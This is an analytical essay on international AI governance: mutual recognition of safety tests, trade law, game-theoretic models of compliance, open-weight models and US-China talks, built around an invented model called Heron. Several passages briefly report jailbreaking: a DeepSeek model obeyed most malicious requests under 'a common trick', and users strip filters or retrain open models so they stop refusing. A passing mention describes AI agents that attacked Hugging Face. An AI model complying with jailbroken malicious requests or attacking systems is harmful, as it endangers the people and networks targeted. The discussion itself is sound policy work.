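Publishing audit results puts some pressure on states to meet the standards. By 2008 all member states had agreed to publish theirs, though AeroSafety World (2008) noted that what a state posted could be a one-page chart. The risk of losing market access adds more pressure. The American regulator, the FAA, sends its own inspectors to judge whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* puts those that do in one category and those that don't in another. Airlines from a country in the lower category can't add new routes to the United States. So the largest market still does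 some checking of its own, even though aviation has a duty of recognition and a worldwide auditor.

Even the best regulators can also lose trust in each other. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, European officials stopped relying on the FAA's approval and carried out their own review and test flights. They let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, two months after the Americans did. An AI agreement should probably allow for this from the start by letting a country suspend recognition for one model or laboratory without leaving the agreement.

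Aviation regulators can learn from millions of flights a year whether certified aircraft are safe. AI testers have far less evidence, because the disasters they most want to prevent haven't happened. An audit could show that a country follows the agreed procedure for testing Heron, but it would provide little evidence on whether the procedure predicts real attacks.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

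*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying the aviation model to AI and adding a penalty. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. It would check whether a country's rules met agreed minimum standards and were enforced. National regulators would continue to deal with developers.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. To get certified, countries might have to write these penalties into their own law. Governments normally have a reason to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this plan a government that failed to punish would risk losing its own certificate. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*,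 suggest that a few major players could start, and the trade rules would give other countries a reason to join.

In Heron's case, the organization would certify the American testing system, and Europe, Britain and Japan would then accept that system's results. Foreign inspectors wouldn't need to enter the developer's offices, which should appeal to governments that worry about theft. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to obtain a laboratory's technology through a monitoring body. The plan leaves out military AI, which they expect to be harder to control. Countries with little expertise could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

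One objection is that a country's certificate gives limited information about any particular model. The FAA was among the world's most respected regulators when it approved the 737 MAX. Trager and colleagues could reply that no regulator catches everything, and that a bad one would miss more. But if even good regulators miss things, that is a reason to combine country certificates with published results for each model.

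The import ban would also be hard to apply. Customs officers can stop a robot that runs Heron, but they can't tell whether an engineer used Heron to design a car door. And if the United States were uncertified, other democracies would have to ban a huge range of American goods or admit that the penalty applied only to smaller countries. Belfield's plan, which relies on chips, avoids the customs problem but gives little leverage over the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

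The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Its *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes the listing as pressure on those countries to improve in order to keep their place in the world economy. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024) warns that the worst-rated countries can have trouble importing food and medicine even when they have the money, and that ratings therefore need to be accurate and unbiased. Yet *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* describes earlier evidence on the effects of being on the FATF's grey list as mixed and sometimes weak. A similar list for AI could badly hurt some poor countries while barely affecting the companies that build frontier models, few of which are based there.

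### What trade law favours

Governments already have some legal reasons to use a common test. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their product rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a rule follows such a standard for a legitimate purpose such as safety, it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that wrote its own version of the Heron test instead of using an international one might have to defend it without that presumption.

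This duty can be enforced. The EU once let traders use the name "sardines" only for a species found mainly in European waters, although an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under names such as "Peruvian sardines". Peru filed a complaint and won in 2002. Under the agreement, members must also accept results from different foreign test procedures where possible, once they are satisfied that those procedures are as good as their own. They can first ask for proof, such as accreditation, that the foreign laboratory is competent. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says that two international accreditation networks, IAF and ILAC, already provide the infrastructure for mutual recognition but would have to extend it to AI.

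But the democracies in Amodei's plan might not get this advantage. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that an international standard must come from a body open to every WTO member, and rejected one from a group that countries could join only by invitation. A benchmark written by a closed group of democracies, or by three American companies, would probably not qualify. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization would have a much better chance, but it would take longer and China would have a say in it.

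The agreement covers goods, so it would apply to a robot with Heron inside. A customer who uses Heron over the internet is probably buying a service, and the WTO's rules on technical standards for services are looser. Those rules allow a group of countries to recognise one another's certificates, as long as other members get a fair chance to join or negotiate a similar deal. Governments can also invoke national security, and in 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals. Trade law therefore gives countries a reason to prefer a common test, but is unlikely to make them adopt one.

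### What frontier AI makes harder

Countries can recognise each other's tests only to a limited extent when those tests are classified, like the National Security Agency's. ICAO's aviation security audits offer a partial solution. Unlike its safety audits, they are confidential, but members share the results through restricted channels. AI testers could share scores, numbers of runs and descriptions of the harness in the same way, while keeping the tasks secret. A few foreign officials with security clearance could inspect the tasks and vouch for them at home.

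If four governments hold copies of Heron without its filter, thieves have four more places to steal it from. This is a strong argument for recognition, because one well-protected laboratory could test the model for all of them. But the other governments would then depend on a tester they couldn't replace. Letting their experts watch the test and choose some of the tasks would reduce that dependence without creating another copy.

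Few countries could evaluate models independently. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their findings, and must be able to run and repeat tests over the long term. In their study of African projects and the institutes' joint exercises, evaluators who designed tests but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. Limited independence isn't confined to poor countries, as one of their examples is the EU's AI Office, which ran tests that others had designed.

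"Mutual" recognition could therefore mean that the United States and Britain issue results and everyone else accepts them. Countries may agree to this, as Cyprus has in the Common Criteria. For frontier AI, the arrangement would be more acceptable if the countries accepting the results could propose tasks, demand a second test and see why the testers had rejected a complaint. Kenya's institute, for instance, has already written tasks on fraud that testers in London might not have thought of.

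Differing legal thresholds can also leave a country with no foreign test results to recognise. Suppose Heron's developer had used 5 × 10^25 operations to train it. That is above the EU's threshold but below California's, and the federal process is voluntary. If no American official had tested Heron, the EU would have to test it or find someone else to do so. Countries could avoid this by letting any participating government request a test, even for a model that falls outside the tester's own law. They would have to agree on who pays, because few legislatures will want to fund tests that only foreign regulators need.

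## Would an agreement hold if some firms and countries stay outside?

Countries that accept each other's tests still can't make every developer and government join them. If an important developer or government stays outside, the members may wonder why they should keep restraining themselves.

### What keeps a company to a rule

A company has a financial reason to follow a rule if it expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking the rule. The expected loss is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, plus what the company would lose if others stopped cooperating.

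Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that solved 52 of 100 practice break-ins, has a yearly turnover of $60 billion. A fine of 3 percent, the rate in the EU's AI Act, would be $1.8 billion. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected fine would be $0.9 billion, which would deter only breaches worth less than that. The developer takes in about $6.9 billion every six weeks. If selling Heron with its faulty filter raised those sales by 10 percent, the developer would gain $0.7 billion, and the fine would be enough to deter it. If sales rose by 20 percent, it would gain $1.4 billion and might take the risk. But rivals might respond to a breach by rushing out their own models and taking $1 billion of its business. At the same odds, that would add $0.5 billion to the expected loss, which is just enough to deter the breach.

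Better detection would help more. Anyone can buy Heron and attack its filter, so a rule about releases is hard to break in secret. With a 90 percent chance of detection, the fine alone would deter breaches worth up to $1.6 billion. Limits on training are easier to evade. The New Indian Express compares them to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering customers' questions. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the same fine would deter only breaches worth less than $0.2 billion.

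Rivals also face this choice again with every new model. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both comply with a rule and 1 point if both cheat, while a company that cheats alone gets 5. Each complies until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. A company that cheats first therefore gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in every later round. If each round counts half as much as the one before, the later losses are worth 1 point, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2. Cooperation holds if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. In symbols, if *d* is the weight of the next round, complying is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which are equal when *d* is 1/2.

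Slow detection makes cooperation harder. If a cheater could collect 5 points twice before its rival noticed, companies would have to value the next round about 71 percent as much as this one to keep cooperating. They also value the next round less if it might never happen. A company that sees a 60 percent chance that the next model will decide the race for good can't give the round after it a weight above 40 percent, which is too low for the agreement to hold. This is a serious problem for any pact about recursive self-improvement, because the people who fear it most also tend to think that the first company to achieve it could win outright.

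*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to two states. If each can quickly detect a breach, the first to defect has only about an even chance of winning the race that follows. Suppose winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, and losing is worth nothing. An even chance of winning is then worth the same as keeping the agreement, so any risk of a catastrophe that ruins both sides makes defecting the worse choice. But if slow detection raised the defector's chance of winning to 90 percent, defecting would be the worse choice only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 44 percent.

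### What the models leave out

These models assume that everyone knows who cheated. In practice, if Heron's developer reported 35 and a rival measured 52, the rival might suspect fraud even if the developer had only used a poor harness. If companies punished every suspected breach forever, an honest mistake could end the agreement. The models also treat a company as a single calculating person, although its engineers may refuse to cut corners or may report those who do. And the payoffs leave out the harm a disaster would do to hospitals and other bystanders.

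People in a race also may not weigh penalties as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option paid more and moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, but it raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so.

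Despite the paper's title, the evidence on falling behind is weaker. A player's position had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they studied 338 people playing a game, not AI companies. Still, if companies behave similarly, raising a fine may achieve less than preventing the first visible breach. In that case, an outsider that openly ignores the rule could do more damage than its own models cause.

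### The United States, Google and Meta

The Paris Declaration of November 2026 has no penalties, so signatories that break it risk only their reputations and the other signatories' cooperation. BetaKit questions how effective the declaration can be without broader support. The United States, Google and Meta are all absent, but some of these absences matter more than others.

Google is the least worrying of the three because it has signed the EU code of practice and is helping to plan the industry's standards authority. Meta has done neither, but it must still obey the AI Act to offer its most powerful models in Europe. Neither company seems to have explained publicly why it didn't sign in Paris.

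No regulator can fine the United States government, and its reluctance to join international AI agreements isn't new. eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration* reports that 60 countries, including China and India, signed a non-binding text at an earlier Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. At that summit, Vice President JD Vance complained about excessive European regulation and warned against working with authoritarian governments. Better wording in November would probably not have overcome those objections.

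Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that if even one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains. Whether this is true depends on the kind of risk. Suppose each of five developers has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster by accident, and a common rule would cut this to 0.5 percent. Without the rule, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6 percent a year. It falls to 3.9 percent if four developers follow the rule, and to 2.5 percent if all five do. The four would remove most of the risk by themselves, unless the fifth took advantage of their restraint to speed up.

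Leicht's claim is much stronger for deliberate misuse, because attackers can choose which model to use. If four models have good filters and an equally capable fifth has none, attackers will use the fifth.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not outsiders. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models, among the Paris signatories. It is harder to say whether an open-weight developer could keep to a benchmark like the Heron rule.

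This already matters because open models seem to be only months behind the frontier. A Townhall commentary puts Meta's open models four months behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It adds that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed, so the best Chinese open models may be further behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates from computing power alone that the United States should be one to two years ahead. Anthropic blames the smaller gap on evasion of export controls and on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. None of these estimates is precise. Townhall opposes the regulation that Amodei wants, and Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from controls on its Chinese rivals.

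If the four-month figure is right, anyone could download a model that solves 52 of the Heron tasks about four months after Heron goes on sale. The Heron rule would still give hospitals and banks those four months to repair their systems. After that, the quality of Heron's filter would matter much less, because attackers could use the downloadable model instead.

Heron's developer runs the model on its own servers, so it can keep the filter on and repair it after release. Users of an open model can delete a separate filter and retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests. A trial in which only 7 of 200 attacks succeed therefore shows little about what will happen after the weights are public. The Heron rule also requires the developer to protect its weights from theft, which makes no sense for a company that publishes them. Applied literally, the rule would ban the open release of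 any model that solved 40 tasks.

A benchmark for open models would therefore have to measure the model without its safeguards, after skilled testers had tried to retrain it for attacks. The developer could then delay publishing the weights until defenders had used a closed model of similar ability to find and repair weaknesses. Such a delay partly protects against hacking, but for biological weapons it may be safer to leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model contains less dangerous knowledge. Testers would still have to check that retraining couldn't easily restore it.

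Even the weaker protection of a filter is often missing. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites a test by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and chose the examples, but CAISI measured the compliance rates directly.

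### Should democracies go first?

Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree before the whole world does, although he says countries needn't take his steps strictly in order. One reason is that democratic allies already trust each other with some military secrets, and they may need to share secret attack tasks. Another is legal accountability. California can sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but foreign governments would struggle even to learn whether a laboratory in China had kept a promise.

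Supporters also think democracies have leverage. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and another that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. It argues that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter controls and less distillation, and that talks with China are most likely to succeed if they have that lead. The United States is already organising the suppliers. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join November's San Francisco Declaration. Together with Japan and South Korea, they would bring in many of the companies the chip industry can't easily replace.

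Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a pathogen designed with an AI model would also threaten people outside the coalition. Poorer countries with weak health systems and poorly defended computers would be among the most exposed. He argues that a closed group would struggle with verification because it couldn't see what happened elsewhere, and with legitimacy because the people it expected to comply would have had no part in writing the rules. Ryan points to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspectors, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He wants the United Nations to begin work on verification and the most exposed states to help set the testing standards.

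The nuclear example partly supports Amodei too. The treaty took effect in 1970 without China or France, which joined in 1992, so an agreement can start without some major powers and add them later. But the treaty's founders included both superpowers. An agreement among democracies would begin with at most one of the two leading AI powers, the United States, and might begin without it because the Trump administration opposes a slowdown.

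*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two rival states would each choose to stop developing superintelligence. In its model, a state that races faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they fear that catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear defeat more. Between these cases, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. A pause is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage, but President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins", quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, implies the largest possible advantage.

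The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a pause. Halting completely is also a much bigger sacrifice than spending six weeks repairing filters, so countries might accept a benchmark even where the paper's model predicts a race.

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei expects the leader to pause and the laggard to race, and he relies on chip controls to stop the laggard. It argues that a greater fear of catastrophe is what changes the laggard's choice in the model. Chip controls could still help, because the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two sides are almost level. But if China sees the controls as an attempt to contain it, its leaders could also become less willing to listen to American warnings.

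The same article argues that it is contradictory to ask the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. If the lead is six months and American companies work at half speed for a year, Chinese developers working at full speed would catch up exactly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. If Chinese companies fell to three-quarters speed, the United States would keep half its lead. The lead would still shrink, and an American slowdown would slow China less as Chinese companies learned to manage without American models.

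### China's answer

The Chinese government reacted badly to Amodei's plan. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused the United States of trying to exclude China from global governance. President Xi Jinping has proposed a governance framework among Global South countries and presents China as a leader in open-source AI. A benchmark that made open release almost impossible would therefore conflict with a central part of China's offer to those countries.

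But Chinese officials do see dangers in AI. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, warned at the same time that hostile forces could use it against critical infrastructure and against China's political and ideological security. Democracies could cooperate with China on protecting infrastructure, but hardly on protecting its ideology. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks China's refusal probably reflects its rivalry with the United States and could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

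Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to talk. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both texts announce an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither mentions a slowdown or a common test.

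On the eve of that round, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It isn't clear whether the November round took place.

The incident channel would need its own benchmark, because each side has to know which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. One trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down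 a hospital. The channel might have been useful if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reached a Chinese network, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the modest results of September's summit may be close to the most that the two countries' current relations allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. In terms of the game described earlier, China still sees a good chance of getting the 5 points.

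### Ways to bring outsiders in

| Method | What an outsider gains by joining | Whom it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitments | It doesn't have to hold back alone | Close rivals, such as Google and Meta | Everyone may wait for someone else |
| Market access | Customers or chips | Developers that sell in large markets | Hard to enforce against free downloads, or against the United States |
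| Shared testing help | Better tests and earlier warnings | Small developers, and countries without their own testers | Large companies have less need of it |
| Open membership | A say in the rules | China and developing countries | Members can't safely share secret tasks with everyone |

Conditional commitments address a developer's fear of being the only one to comply. A promise could take effect once the developers of four of the five strongest models had accepted it, so no single company could block it by refusing. Competition law could be a problem if the companies arranged this among themselves, but governments could write the same condition into a law or treaty.

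Making market access depend on meeting the benchmarks is the strongest method for companies that already sell widely. Losing European customers could cost Meta far more than a fine. The threat is weaker against a Chinese laboratory that releases its model weights for free and earns little in Europe. It could also fail against a large company if customers disliked losing the model more than they feared its risks.

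A government institute could offer to test an open model before its weights became public and privately warn the developer about the attacks that worked. This help would cost little, threaten nobody, and give defenders some notice. Google would gain little from it, but it might appeal to a start-up that can't afford to hire a team to attack its models.

The Paris text remains open to new signatories, but nobody else appears to have signed. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, suggests that an open agreement grows faster when members gain benefits and non-members face penalties. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Eventually every member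 of the United Nations joined. But manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and customs officers can inspect a tank of gas much more easily than a file of model weights.

An AI agreement could also let any country use the reporting format and help write the public part of the test, while showing the secret tasks only to trusted members. American and Chinese testers could even start by each running a retired set of tasks on the same Chinese open-weight model at home and comparing scores. Neither side would have to show the other an unreleased model.
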